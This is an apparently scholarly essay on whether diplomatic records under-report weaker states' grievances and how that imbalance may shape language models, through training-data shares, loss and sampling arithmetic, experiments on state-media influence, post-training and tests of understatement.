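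The declarations also do not name the United States or explain why the islands accepted the paragraph. The islands had gained a reference to limiting warming to 1.5°C, and the official texts do not show whether they gave up compensation in return. A state files a declaration to protect a legal claim it may want to make later. It has no similar reason to file a complaint about how other delegations treated it on the last night of the talks.

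### Grievances that are public, official and blunt

Much of the official record is blunt. Developing countries wrote some of the best-known UN documents, which consist largely of weaker states' grievances. This seriously weakens the claim that the official record hides such grievances.

On 1 May 1974 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order. The Declaration describes colonial domination, racial discrimination and neo-colonialism as among the greatest obstacles to developing countries' progress, and includes the complaint that these countries have 70% of the world's people but only 30% of its income. These grievances appear in the opening paragraphs of the final text, even though final texts are usually the records that preserve the least dissent.

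In this case, adoption by consensus hid the dissent of rich countries. The Assembly adopted the Declaration without a vote, and the American ambassador, John Scali, then told the meeting that it did not represent a real consensus. Other Western governments also stated reservations. Someone who read only the Declaration would underestimate the objections of the most powerful states present.

In December of the same year the Assembly voted on the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which asserted, among other things, a state's right to nationalise foreign property and to settle compensation under its own law. In this case the official record shows who disagreed with whom. The vote was 120 in favour and 6 against, with 10 abstentions, and the states that voted no were Belgium, Denmark, Luxembourg, West Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

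Developing countries have also been blunt at the end of failed negotiations. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, a small group of leaders drew up an accord and presented it to everyone else. Sudan's Lumumba Di-Aping, the chief negotiator of the Group of 77, said in the closing session that Africa was being asked to sign a "suicide pact". Tuvalu's delegate compared the money on offer to "30 pieces of silver". Both attacked a specific deal, and other speakers complained about how a few countries had made it. The conference took note of the accord instead of adopting it.

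Jahangir and Hendrix collected what governments outside the main AI powers said about AI during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026. Barbados's prime minister said that rules for AI must be ones "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which supplies much of the world's cobalt, warned that the digital divide must not become "an intelligence divide". Nigeria refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". At a Security Council briefing the same week, Pakistan's foreign minister said he took calls to slow the development of frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" by a few countries or companies.

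The UN General Assembly and Security Council publish verbatim records of their meetings, including speeches in which developing countries state their grievances. The Assembly's general debate adds dozens more of these speeches every September. A model trained on UN documents would have plenty of such complaints to learn from, so if it left them out, the politeness of diplomatic records could not be the main reason.

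### Which grievances survive

In the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix quote from these speeches, no government accuses another by name. The 1974 Declaration blames colonialism without listing the colonisers. The Group of 77 and China mentioned "immense pressures" in its 2023 statement on the high seas treaty but did not say who had applied them. Official records preserve general grievances like these well, which many states share and voice on occasions when governments expect to make speeches.

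Official diplomatic records are more likely to leave out the details of a disagreement than the disagreement itself. They often omit details such as which delegation blocked a proposal, what it threatened or offered, and who was absent when the others settled the wording. Much of this happens in meetings without a record, and a government that will later want something from a partner has reason not to repeat it in public.

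Some complaints about procedure survive in the record. Barbados's demand for a say in the rules and Nicaragua's protest about the high seas talks survive because a minister or delegate made them in open session, but both give little detail. The complaints at Copenhagen were more specific, but by then the speakers were trying to stop the deal and had less to gain from restraint. A procedural grievance seems most likely to disappear from the record when the talks succeed and the aggrieved state goes along with the result.

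The evidence for this division is uneven. Under the rules on records, a complaint voiced only in an informal meeting will not appear in an official record of that meeting. It may still appear in a later speech or written submission, and nobody seems to have counted how often this happens. Examples of public anger are also easier to find than examples of silence, because unrecorded complaints cannot be quoted. Researchers could test the division directly by asking delegates soon after a negotiation to list their grievances in confidence, then searching the official records for each one. If specific complaints turned up as often as general ones, the first step of the argument would be wrong. On present evidence, that step holds for the details of particular negotiations but not for developing countries' broad criticisms of the international order.

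## Whether weaker states lose more from what goes unrecorded

American and Tuvaluan ambassadors both leave complaints unspoken out of courtesy, so the second step of the argument, that less powerful states lose more from what goes unrecorded, needs another explanation. These states may have too few staff to write their objections down, or may depend on aid from the states they would criticise. Other governments may also shut them out of important meetings, or control the archives where evidence for their complaints would later turn up.

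### Too few people to object

A state has to notice a problem in a draft before it can object to it. On 17 December 2009, the day before the Copenhagen climate conference was due to end, delegates set up nine drafting groups at once, on subjects from finance to forests. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), the groups reported back late that evening and again at three the next morning. A delegation with five negotiators could follow at most five of the nine groups.

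People from developing countries, including the Gambia, Ghana and Zimbabwe, led or jointly led eight of these groups. But a Gambian diplomat who chairs a group on capacity building has less time to argue for the Gambia. Blocs divide some of the work among their members. Small states also cope by choosing which subjects to work on, as Diana Panke describes in *Dwarfs in International Negotiations* (2012). A state that concentrates on sea-level rise may say nothing about forests, and that silence doesn't show whether it had grievances about them.

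Written comments take even more staff time. The International Law Commission sends its drafts to governments, and a useful reply needs a lawyer who can spend weeks on the text. In a blog post on structural inequality in international law, the lawyer Alabdali quotes the Commission's chair, who said in 2023 that there were "still limitations in the number of participation of member States". Alabdali does not count comments by region, so the quotation shows that too few states take part, but not whether the missing ones are mostly poor. Comparing each region's share of comments with its share of UN members would settle that.

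The post gives figures for related institutions. Western Europe and the states grouped with it at the UN supplied 72% of the International Court of Justice's 61 staff, and Africa supplied less than 5%. According to a 2019 report, over 64% of UN interns came from high-income countries and 2% from low-income ones. These jobs teach people how to draft legal texts, and poor countries get few of them, though court staff and interns do not speak for their governments. Alabdali adds that poorer states' attendance at treaty talks depends partly on voluntary trust funds, which tend to run short.

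A shortage of staff is a good explanation for missing technical objections, such as a clause-by-clause critique of a draft. It is a much weaker explanation for missing protests, because a single delegate can protest by speaking at a meeting.

### Aid, votes and silence

Economists have studied how aid affects votes at the UN, which is easier to measure than how it affects complaints. Ten of the Security Council's 15 seats rotate among states that serve two-year terms. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the American aid that developing countries received on and off the Council between 1946 and 2001. In simplified form, they estimated:

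ln(aid) = a + b × member + controls

Here "member" is 1 in years when the country sits on the Council and 0 otherwise. The controls account for each country's usual level of aid, worldwide changes from year to year and regional trends. The estimate of b was 0.466, and since e^0.466 is about 1.59, a seat was associated with 59% more aid. On the sample's average of $26 million a year, that is about $16 million more. The estimate is imprecise and meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance.

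The timing of the aid is more persuasive. Kuziemko and Werker ranked years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Security Council. Members received essentially no extra American aid in the third of years with the fewest articles, and nearly 170% more in the third with the most. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election to the Council, rose in the election year and returned to about its old level within two years of the end of the term. If a seat had merely drawn attention to a country's poverty, the aid should have lasted longer. Aid from UN agencies followed a similar but weaker pattern, driven mostly by UNICEF, the children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence.

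*Buying Votes and International Organizations* links the money to how members voted on the Council from 1960 to 2015. Allies of the United States that voted with it received more American aid, while less friendly states that voted with it received loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) instead. The study's explanation is that the US government wanted to hide favours to unpopular governments from American voters.

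The extra aid that poor countries receive while on the Security Council does not show that they withhold complaints. A member that sells its vote can still criticise the resolution when it explains the vote. The aid also shows that a seat gives a poor country some leverage. To show that aid buys silence, researchers would need to compare what the same government said about a donor in years of high and low aid. Kuziemko and Werker do mention one punishment. The United States cut aid to Yemen after it refused to vote for the use of force against Iraq. This may have taught other governments to be careful, but Yemen itself had dissented openly.

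*Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states that give more aid are more likely to win election to the Council. The General Assembly elects members by secret ballot, so a donor cannot check how a recipient voted. Recipients' gratitude may therefore explain this result as well as fear does.

Namira Negm, then the African Union's legal counsel, said on a 2021 panel that countries could speak freely against UN ideas in the African Union "but not in the UN", because they feared a political backlash. The panel was about Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL), a school of scholarship that criticises how international law treats formerly colonised states. Odinkalu published excerpts, including this remark, in *Re-Examining Third World Approaches to Decolonizing International Law (TWAIL)*. Negm gave no examples, and the remark is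 one official's impression, though Negm's job was to advise African governments. If Negm is right, some complaints missing from UN records may be in African Union documents, which a tool that searched only UN texts would miss.

### Small meetings at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has more than 160 members and takes decisions by consensus, but members work out many of the compromises beforehand in "Green Room" meetings. According to the WTO's own guide, *Understanding the WTO*, 20 to 40 delegations attend these meetings, which leaves out at least 120 members. Coordinators of regional groups attend on behalf of some of the others. *Understanding the WTO* acknowledges that delegations have sometimes felt that compromises could be "struck behind their backs", and describes reporting back to the full membership as the remedy.

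Most of what outsiders know about the pressure on weaker states in trade talks comes from interviews. *Behind the Scenes at the WTO* (2003), by Fatoumata Jawara and Aileen Kwa, draws on interviews with Geneva delegates about the WTO's 2001 conference in Doha. Delegates described offers of aid and trade preferences, threats to withdraw them, and calls to their capitals complaining about outspoken ambassadors. Official records tend to lack such specific grievances. But many of the sources were anonymous, which makes their accounts hard to check, and Jawara and Kwa were critics of the WTO.

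India's commerce minister, Murasoli Maran, complained on the record at the Doha conference that the preparations seemed a mere formality and that "we are being coerced against our will". India could be blunt because it had a large market and was among the countries that others had to consult. A small state that relied on trade preferences would have risked more by making the same speech.

Closed meetings also keep grievances out of the record even when no one is afraid to speak. Delegates who were left out can complain about being excluded, but they can't report what happened inside. Those who could report it have usually accepted the result, so they have less reason to complain.

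### Who keeps the files

Powerful states publish much of their own diplomatic history. The United States has published edited volumes of its diplomatic papers since 1861 in the series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. A 1991 law requires the series to be "thorough, accurate, and reliable" and sets a 30-year target for publication, though agencies can withhold documents. Britain, France and Australia have similar series, but few poor states can afford one. A historian studying a meeting between Washington and a small government will therefore often rely on the American account, which may include the small government's complaint, but in an American official's words.

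Britain also took away or destroyed records that new states might have used. In 1961 the colonial secretary, Iain Macleod, instructed that governments of newly independent countries should not inherit papers that "might embarrass Her Majesty's Government". Officials burned some files, sank others at sea and shipped thousands to Britain. Kenya asked for its files back as early as 1967 without success. The British government acknowledged the collection, now known as the "migrated archives", only in 2011, during a court case brought by Kenyans who had suffered torture in detention camps in the 1950s. The government then began to open the collection, about 8,800 files from 37 former colonies, to the public.

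Kenyan survivors described the abuse for decades without the files to support them, so removing the files hid the evidence for their grievance more than the grievance itself. When the files became public, they made the survivors' accounts much harder to deny, and in 2013 Britain agreed to pay £19.9 million to settle the claims of more than 5,000 people. Without the files, a language model would have learned of the abuse mainly as an allegation that Britain disputed.

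### The Copenhagen cables

A leak in 2010 made it possible to compare what some governments said in public and in private about the Copenhagen Accord. The accord, drawn up in December 2009, promised poor countries $30 billion in climate aid over three years but let each state choose its own emissions target. Leaders of 26 countries drafted it in what Khor's *Copenhagen ends by only “noting” an Accord after much wrangling* calls a "secretive meeting". After the full conference failed to adopt it, the United States pressed governments to sign up. WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, obtained American diplomatic cables about this campaign, dated up to the end of February 2010.

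The UN climate convention's official conference report only outlines the public dispute over the accord. It counts 40 parties that spoke after the president presented the text, and notes that "many" had concerns about how it came about and "a number" objected formally. It doesn't name the objectors, although a footnote points to a recording of the debate. Earth Negotiations Bulletin does name them, and reports that Tuvalu said others had offered it money "to betray our people and sell our future" and that Bolivia objected to having only 60 minutes to decide on "the lives of millions of people".

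Other less powerful states defended the accord, so the dispute also divided developing countries. Grenada, speaking for the Alliance of Small Island States, had taken part in the small meeting and called the process "sincere and legitimate". Papua New Guinea blamed members of the Group of 77 and China for sending officials who struck out much of the substance.

The table compares public positions with what American diplomats reported.

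| Government | In public | In the cables |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | Supported the accord on behalf of the African Union | Complained that the United States seemed to oppose a panel to monitor climate aid |
| Maldives | Supported the accord but regretted the lack of a 1.5°C limit | Called IMF loan conditions "harsh" and mentioned projects worth about $50 million |
| Bolivia | Denounced the accord as undemocratic | Thanked Denmark for aid and refused to discuss climate |
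| European Union | Supported the accord | Told the United States that it was muting its criticism |

Only Ethiopia's entry is a less powerful state's complaint about how a stronger one was carrying out the accord. In *Under Secretary Otero's Meeting with Ethiopian Prime Minister Meles Zenawi* (2010), a cable text published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, Meles recalls that President Obama had personally assured him the money would be available. Contacts at the UN had since told him that Washington did not support his monitoring panel. The complaint is specific, but it arose after the conference, so the conference's records could not have included it.

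The press read more into this meeting than the cable supports. *WikiLeaks Cables Reveal How US Manipulated Climate Accord* (2010), a *Guardian* article reprinted by Common Dreams, describes a "blunt US threat" to Meles to sign the accord or see discussion end, and dates the meeting a year too early. The cable contains no threat. It records that the American under secretary "urged" Meles to sign and described the accord as a starting point for further discussion, though the American diplomat who took the notes may have softened the exchange.

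Another cable, dated 29 December 2009 and also published by Scoop, suggests that Ethiopia's officials were content with the accord's main promise. A senior environmental official told an American diplomat that on finance Africa "got what we asked for". The head of an Ethiopian environmental group, interviewed for the same cable, thought the sum inadequate and complained that the United States and four other countries had written the final text. Here the private record contains a civil society grievance that the state did not share.

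The Maldives was suspected of trading its support for the Copenhagen Accord for aid because its ambassador mentioned the $50 million in projects to Jonathan Pershing, the deputy American climate envoy. The cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2010) dates that meeting to 23 February 2010. In Maldives Independent's *Maldives disputes allegations of US “climate bribe” to support Copenhagen Accord* (2010), the foreign minister says the country had joined the accord on 19 December 2009, within hours of the end of the conference. A letter from the Maldives Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2010) dated 29 January refers to that decision, and the heading of an American cable of 20 January, also in Scoop's collection, already lists the Maldives as "on board". An offer made in February cannot have bought the country's support in December, although it may have hoped for aid all along.

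The cables are clearer about how officials in rich countries thought. In a cable published by Scoop, the EU's climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, told Pershing that small island states "could be our best allies" because they needed financing. Michael Froman, a White House adviser, agreed on the need to "neutralize, co-opt or marginalize" countries such as Bolivia, Ecuador and Nicaragua, according to Democracy Now!'s *Cancun, Climate Change and WikiLeaks* (2010). A Dutch negotiator drafted messages asking countries that received Dutch aid for their support. The American who wrote the cable called this unprecedented for the Netherlands. The negotiator later said it would be difficult to make support a condition of climate aid.

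The most serious pressure was public, so the grievance it caused was known without a leak. In April 2010, after the leaked cables end, the United States cut climate aid to Bolivia and Ecuador because they opposed the accord. Bolivia's UN ambassador called the cut "blackmail" in Democracy Now!'s *Bolivian UN Ambassador Pablo Solón Reacts* (2010) and said the Americans had stated their reason openly. Bolivia was also louder in public than in private, at least according to a Danish ambassador who described President Morales's meeting with Denmark's prime minister to an American diplomat.

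American officials lobbied rich countries as well as poor ones. Diplomats urged Angola to join the accord, and a senior official also pressed Saudi Arabia, as Scientific American reported. Saudi Arabia may have had less to lose by refusing, since it did not depend on American aid.

### What one leak can prove

These cables are good evidence of when conversations took place and what American officials considered worth reporting, but weaker evidence of what the other side thought. Pershing approved the cable about his own talk with Hedegaard. Leonzon (2010) reported in *EU Climate Chief Rebuts 'One-sided' Leaked US Embassy Cables* that Hedegaard called the cable "one sided and selective". Ethiopia's or the Maldives' notes of the same meetings might be quite different.

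Even an accurate cable records only what a weaker state was willing to tell a stronger one. Meles spoke confidentially, but he was speaking to American officials. In James Scott's terms, he was still performing in front of the powerful, and the "hidden transcript" would be what Ethiopian officials said to one another afterwards. A cable that contains no complaint is therefore weak evidence that nobody had one.

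The leak also can't show how often states hold complaints back, because the evidence is a handful of conversations chosen by American diplomats and then by journalists. A commentary in E-International Relations reported that a search of the *Guardian*'s database for "climate change" found 14 cables, and concluded that they revealed what virtually any professor of international relations would expect. For the inequality claim, the cables establish that some officials saw poor countries' need for money as a source of support, and that at least one leader took a specific complaint to Washington in private while backing the accord in public.

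### Stronger states hide grievances too

Powerful parties can also keep quiet. In the cables, Hedegaard told Froman she hoped the United States had noticed the EU "muting its criticism" to be constructive. Resources' *WikiLeaks Before Durban* discusses a cable reporting that India, too, was unhappy with the accord's wording. Rich states need allies and have trade to protect, so they also have reasons to keep their complaints private. They may hide as many grievances as poor states do, or more, because they take part in more negotiations.

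Less powerful states also have an advantage in the General Assembly that they lack elsewhere, which Negm described to the 2021 panel as "the power of the numbers". A complaint shared by a hundred governments leaves none of them very exposed, which helps explain why broad grievances fill the Assembly's records while bilateral ones are scarce.

Some less powerful states prefer secrecy because it helps them. In the February cable, an American official offered the Maldives quiet help in winning a seat on the UN Human Rights Council. The ambassador welcomed the offer and said the country might accept it, but that the Maldives had to be seen to earn the seat itself. When the cables came out, its president faced questions on the BBC about a supposed bribe, and its foreign minister complained of a "smear". Private complaints can also get results. An American official promised to look into Meles's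 concern, which might have been harder after a public accusation. A grievance that a state withholds for such reasons is still missing from the record, but the state may not want it there.

### Where the inequality holds

The case that weaker states lose more is strongest for specific complaints against a government whose money or market the complaining state needs. The aid studies show that donors use money to influence votes, Negm and the WTO interviews describe fear of retaliation, and the cables contain one clear example. A rich state may be just as polite, but it risks less by speaking and can more easily change its mind later. The case is also reasonable for technical objections, which take staff to write, but the evidence there is more about the burden on small delegations than the number of objections lost.

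Some dependent states still protest openly. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and relies heavily on foreign aid, yet it made one of the harshest speeches at the Copenhagen climate summit. Bolivia kept protesting after it lost money. Both had already decided to oppose the deal, so they had no compromise to protect. The grievances most likely to go unrecorded are those of states that need a stronger partner and have chosen to go along with it.

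The gap may widen over time because rich governments have more money to preserve, declassify and publish their records. The EU's muted criticism and Ethiopia's complaint were both private in early 2010, and became public only because the United States had written them down and someone leaked the files. Without a leak, historians would have to wait for the archives to open. Two states may be equally likely to record a grievance in a confidential file but differ greatly in the chance that anyone outside the government ever reads it.

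## How a diplomatic record becomes a model's answer

The third step of the argument is that on many diplomatic questions, most of the text a model can reach is official or derived from official text. This can be true even though UN documents are a tiny part of the text that language models learn from, because the relevant share is the share of text on the subject of the question. For an obscure treaty, that share can be high.

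### How much UN text corpora contain

The UN Parallel Corpus collects UN documents from 1990 to 2014. The part that matches up all six official languages has about 335 million English tokens (words or parts of words), according to *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?* (Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Hoang, 2016). *UPRPRC* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer collection, covering 2000 to 2023, that has 713 million.

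Corpora for training language models are thousands of times larger than the UN Parallel Corpus. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open corpus of about two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. The UN Parallel Corpus is about 0.017% of that size. Common Corpus has its own, larger set of UN documents in all six official UN languages, but that set makes up only 0.09% of the total.

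| Source in Common Corpus | Tokens (billions) | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| US patent office | 200.5 | 10.0% |
| EU legislation (EUR-Lex) | 65.0 | 3.3% |
| World Trade Organization | 2.8 | 0.14% |
| UN Digital Library | 1.8 | 0.09% |
| OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | 0.6 | 0.03% |
| GATT, the WTO's predecessor | 0.2 | 0.01% |

Government and legal text makes up a fifth of Common Corpus, but about half of that text comes from the US patent office, which supplies more than 100 times as many tokens as the UN.

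Most commercial models learn largely from web pages. Dodge, Sap and colleagues, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a cleaned copy of the English-language web from April 2019 with 156 billion tokens. Patents, Wikipedia and American newspapers were among its largest sources. The US government's .gov addresses supplied a significant amount of text, but no UN site was among the 25 largest websites. About half of the pages in a sample came from servers in the United States. For every 1,000 pages from American servers, 34 came from servers in India and fewer than one from Nigeria. These figures understate how much Nigerians write, because many Nigerian sites use servers abroad, but they still suggest that C4 contains little of the local journalism that might report a weaker state's complaints.

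File formats may also matter. According to Langlais and colleagues, programs that copy the web mostly collect ordinary web pages and often miss long PDF documents. UN press releases are web pages, while meeting records are usually PDF or Word files. A web corpus could therefore include the announcement that a treaty was adopted but not the record in which states voiced their reservations. This is a guess based on how the programs work, and a developer that extracts text from PDFs would avoid the problem.

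Outsiders can't check what data the leading companies train their models on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on how much they disclose. Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, concludes that training data "continues to be opaque". A California law has required developers to publish summaries of their datasets since January 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all done so, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. But a list of the kinds of sources used would not show how many documents about a given treaty came from governments.

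*Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides data on which web addresses three open corpora kept. Researchers could use it to compare the number of pages from UN sites with the number from campaign groups that follow the same negotiations.

### The share of text on one subject

When someone asks about a treaty, the model's answer depends mainly on text about that treaty and others like it. Patents and recipes hardly matter. The useful measure is therefore:

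official share = official tokens on the subject ÷ all tokens on the subject

Suppose a corpus of 15 trillion tokens has two million about an obscure UN committee, and 1.8 million of those are from official text. That official text is about 0.00001% of the corpus but 90% of the text about the committee. For a famous dispute, such as the collapse of the 1999 Seattle trade talks, the corpus might have five million official tokens and 95 million from journalists, scholars and campaigners. There would be more official text than for the committee, but it would make up only 5% of the text on the subject. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the official share for any treaty.

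Researchers have measured the same effect with Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for wording from state-directed news in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus of web text. They compared its documents with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 200,000 articles from an app that promotes approved content. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long stretches of text with these articles. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the figure was between 3% and 24%.

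Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The official wording had mostly spread elsewhere on the web, so counting government web addresses would have missed most of it. UN press releases may spread similarly when news sites reprint them. Researchers could run the same test on a treaty by searching a corpus for phrases from the UN's announcements.

The share of official text in training data may also be growing. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that websites' terms of service restrict the copying of 45% of C4. Newspapers have reason to charge for their work or block copying, while governments and the UN want people to read theirs. If developers respect the restrictions, their new corpora will lose more journalism than official text, although some developers pay publishers for access.

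The third step is therefore plausible for obscure technical talks but probably false for famous disputes. It is true by design for a tool that searches only UN documents.

### What training rewards

In pretraining, developers adjust a model to make this quantity, known as the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens in the corpus, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to that token given the ones before it. The sum runs over every position. The formula has no term for whether a passage is true or who wrote it. If many documents describe a treaty in the same way, that description adds more terms to the sum, so it influences the model more than a description found in only a few.

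Suppose a corpus has 100 passages that judge a treaty. Ninety praise it and ten criticise it, and they all begin with the same words, so the model can't tell from the opening which kind will follow. If the model gives praise a probability of q, its average loss on that choice is:

−0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q)

The loss is smallest, about 0.33, when q is 0.9. A model that was 99% sure of praise would have a higher loss, about 0.47, because of the large penalty whenever criticism appeared. Training therefore pushes the model to match the proportions in the corpus, which preserves the minority view.

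What users see also depends on how the program picks words from these probabilities. If it samples in proportion to them, about 10% of answers will be critical, so about nine users in ten will read no criticism even though the model has learned the proportions in its corpus exactly. If it always chooses the most likely continuation, no answers will be critical. Developers often use a setting called temperature to get a result in between. The program raises each probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities of praise and criticism become 0.81 and 0.01 before rescaling, so about 1.2% of answers are critical.

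This example leaves out a lot:

- **Mixed answers.** An answer can include both views. A model might always write that most governments welcomed the treaty but some objected.
- **The question.** Someone who asks what critics said makes the ten critical passages the relevant ones, and ten may be enough for a good answer.
- **Other treaties.** A model can apply what it learned from disputes over similar treaties, so its view of one treaty does not rest on 100 passages.
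- **Cleaning.** Developers remove duplicates. If 80 of the 90 favourable passages were copies of one press release, deleting the extra copies would leave 11 favourable passages and 10 critical ones.

The example also assumes that critical passages are openly critical. If a model treats veiled complaints as praise, the share of criticism in its training data is effectively lower than 10%.

### What the experiments with state media show

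The experiments by Waight and colleagues are the best evidence for the fourth step, that models reproduce the emphasis of the text they are trained on. They counted state wording in CulturaX in the first of their six studies, and in the other five they tested whether such text changes what models write.

In one study, researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13b, a small model from Meta whose original corpus had very little Chinese. They gave separate copies three kinds of Chinese text: news that the government had scripted, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, and ordinary web pages. Every copy then received the same basic post-training in English. The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of the model without the extra text and judged which was more favourable to the Chinese government.

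After training on 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the extra text had made no difference. The 80% figure does not measure how much more favourable the answers were. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but a version trained on 64,000 scripted documents answered that China was a democracy. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but the effect was smaller. The comparison with other state news is the most useful for the argument about diplomatic records, because both sets came from controlled media and covered similar events. They differed mainly in how closely the government had directed the wording.

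One limit of the experiment is that the model saw these documents at the end of training, when documents tend to influence it more. The researchers also couldn't repeat the test on a commercial model, so they looked for signs of the same influence in existing ones. They gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 1,000 phrases typical of state-directed media. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases almost exactly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This suggests that the models had seen the state's text in training.

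Nine research assistants then compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 53%, close to chance. A fifth study, which used an AI judge, found the same pattern for questions that real users had asked.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. Models answered about 134 questions per country, once in English and once in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable to its government than the English one. The study shows only a correlation, since countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways. But the pattern did not appear when the researchers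 used the same languages to ask about the United States or China, which makes it less likely that some languages produce more positive answers regardless of the subject.

The models in the published paper were old by the time it appeared in May 2026, so the researchers repeated the work on newer ones. *Cross-National Audit*, a page on their website, lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several others. A panel of six models judged most of the answers, and the researchers left out questions that a model had refused. The researchers' Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, reports that the findings held. Companies have since released stronger models, but the pattern had already lasted through several generations.

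### Why state media also complicate the argument

These studies show that the wording of official text can change a model's answers, but they do not show that it hides the grievances of weaker states. In some ways they suggest that official text can give a weaker government's views more weight. Turkmenistan has little leverage in world negotiations, but it controls its media tightly, and a question about Turkmen politics is likely to get an answer more favorable to the government if asked in Turkmen than in English.

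Waight and colleagues measured how favourably models described governments, but did not test whether the models repeated those governments' complaints about other states. Controlled media may well publish such complaints, since blaming foreigners often helps a government. If so, a model might report a country's grievances more fully in that country's language than in English. It might also leave out citizens' grievances against their rulers.

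Few of the less powerful states could benefit from this. The researchers expect an institution's influence to be strongest when it produces a lot of text on a subject, uses consistent phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. Most African, Caribbean and Pacific governments use English, French or another widely shared language in their diplomacy. South Africa is the only African country among the 37, and there are no Pacific island states.

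UN documents meet some of these conditions. They repeat the same phrases for decades, and on an obscure subject they may be most of the available text. But the UN publishes mainly in widely spoken languages and cannot stop newspapers from criticising a treaty. China spreads its own text and removes critical text, so UN documents probably have a weaker effect than Chinese state media.

### Whether models understand diplomatic understatement

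The chatbot that Ziegler and colleagues tested in 2023 missed the disagreement behind polite diplomatic phrases. Newer models seem better at detecting it, though few tests have used diplomatic text.

*Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025) used a model to identify governments' positions on the Iraq war from their speeches in the UN General Assembly. France had said that "force cannot be the sole response" and warned against "unilateral preventive action". The model classed the French speech as opposed to the war and the American speech as supporting it. It classed the Saudi speech, which emphasised diplomacy and welcomed Iraq's acceptance of inspectors, as neither. These are sensible readings of cautious language, but the war has been so widely discussed that the model may have already learned France's position in training. A Pacific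 delegation's remark about a fisheries text would be a harder test because far less has been written about it.

Tests on other kinds of text give mixed results. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, found that models were fairly good at understanding what a speaker implies in conversation, but they repeatedly gave familiar interpretations without looking closely at the wording. In one example, a speaker promises a long backstory and a friend replies, "Drop the lore man," which could mean "tell me" or "leave it out". Gemini mentioned the second meaning but dismissed it. Models could similarly take the polite phrases in UN documents at face value.

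*Illusion of Alignment* (2026) studies a closely related problem, in which people seem to agree but understand the agreement differently. Its method is to write multiple-choice questions that participants would answer differently if their understandings differed. A small model trained for this task matched leading commercial models on artificial dialogues and outperformed them in real meetings. The high seas treaty's ambiguous wording on the common heritage of humankind is an obvious subject for such a question. But the artificial dialogues had only two speakers, and the researchers had planted the disagreements. A UN negotiation involves almost 200 states, some of which want to keep their disagreement hidden.

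*PILAPS* (2026) tests indirect speech in English and Chinese with 1,886 questions, many about everyday replies that imply yes or no. Diplomats follow different conventions, so a high score would be weak evidence that a model understands UN reports. A better template for a diplomatic test is the collection of Italian political speeches that Paci (2025) used, in which annotators had marked what the speakers implied. Former delegates could mark UN statements in the same way. Researchers could then check whether models find the same complaints, and whether they also find complaints that were never there.

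Even perfect reading would not recover the names and reasons that a record leaves out.

### Post-training and the balanced tone

Post-training can make a critical answer either rarer or more common. In a widely used method, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and developers train a scoring program on their choices. They then adjust the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from what it learned in pretraining. The ideal result is:

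new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. In the treaty example, 90% of answers are favourable and 10% are critical. If the critical answer's score divided by β is 2 lower than the favourable answer's, the share of critical answers falls to about 1.5%. If it is 2 higher, the share rises to about 45%. Which of these happens depends on what the people who compare answers prefer.

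Developers generally want models to be balanced on political subjects. This probably helps some grievances get mentioned, because a model that has learned to present both sides may include criticism in nearly every answer, even if only a tenth of its training text was critical. But the criticism can lose its detail, because a balanced sentence such as "Developing countries welcomed the treaty, though some raised concerns" can be as vague as a chair's summary.

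There is some evidence that post-training does not remove a slant learned earlier. The altered versions of Llama 2 kept their slant after post-training in English, although that training was very basic. The newer commercial models had received far more post-training, and their answers about governments still differed between languages.

In voting tests, models readily agree with official text. *UNSC-Bench* (2026) had 26 models vote on 469 Security Council resolutions. When they were not assigned a country to represent, the models voted yes so often that their records matched none of the five permanent members'. This may reflect a habit of agreement from post-training or just the resolutions' appealing language, and the test cannot separate the two.

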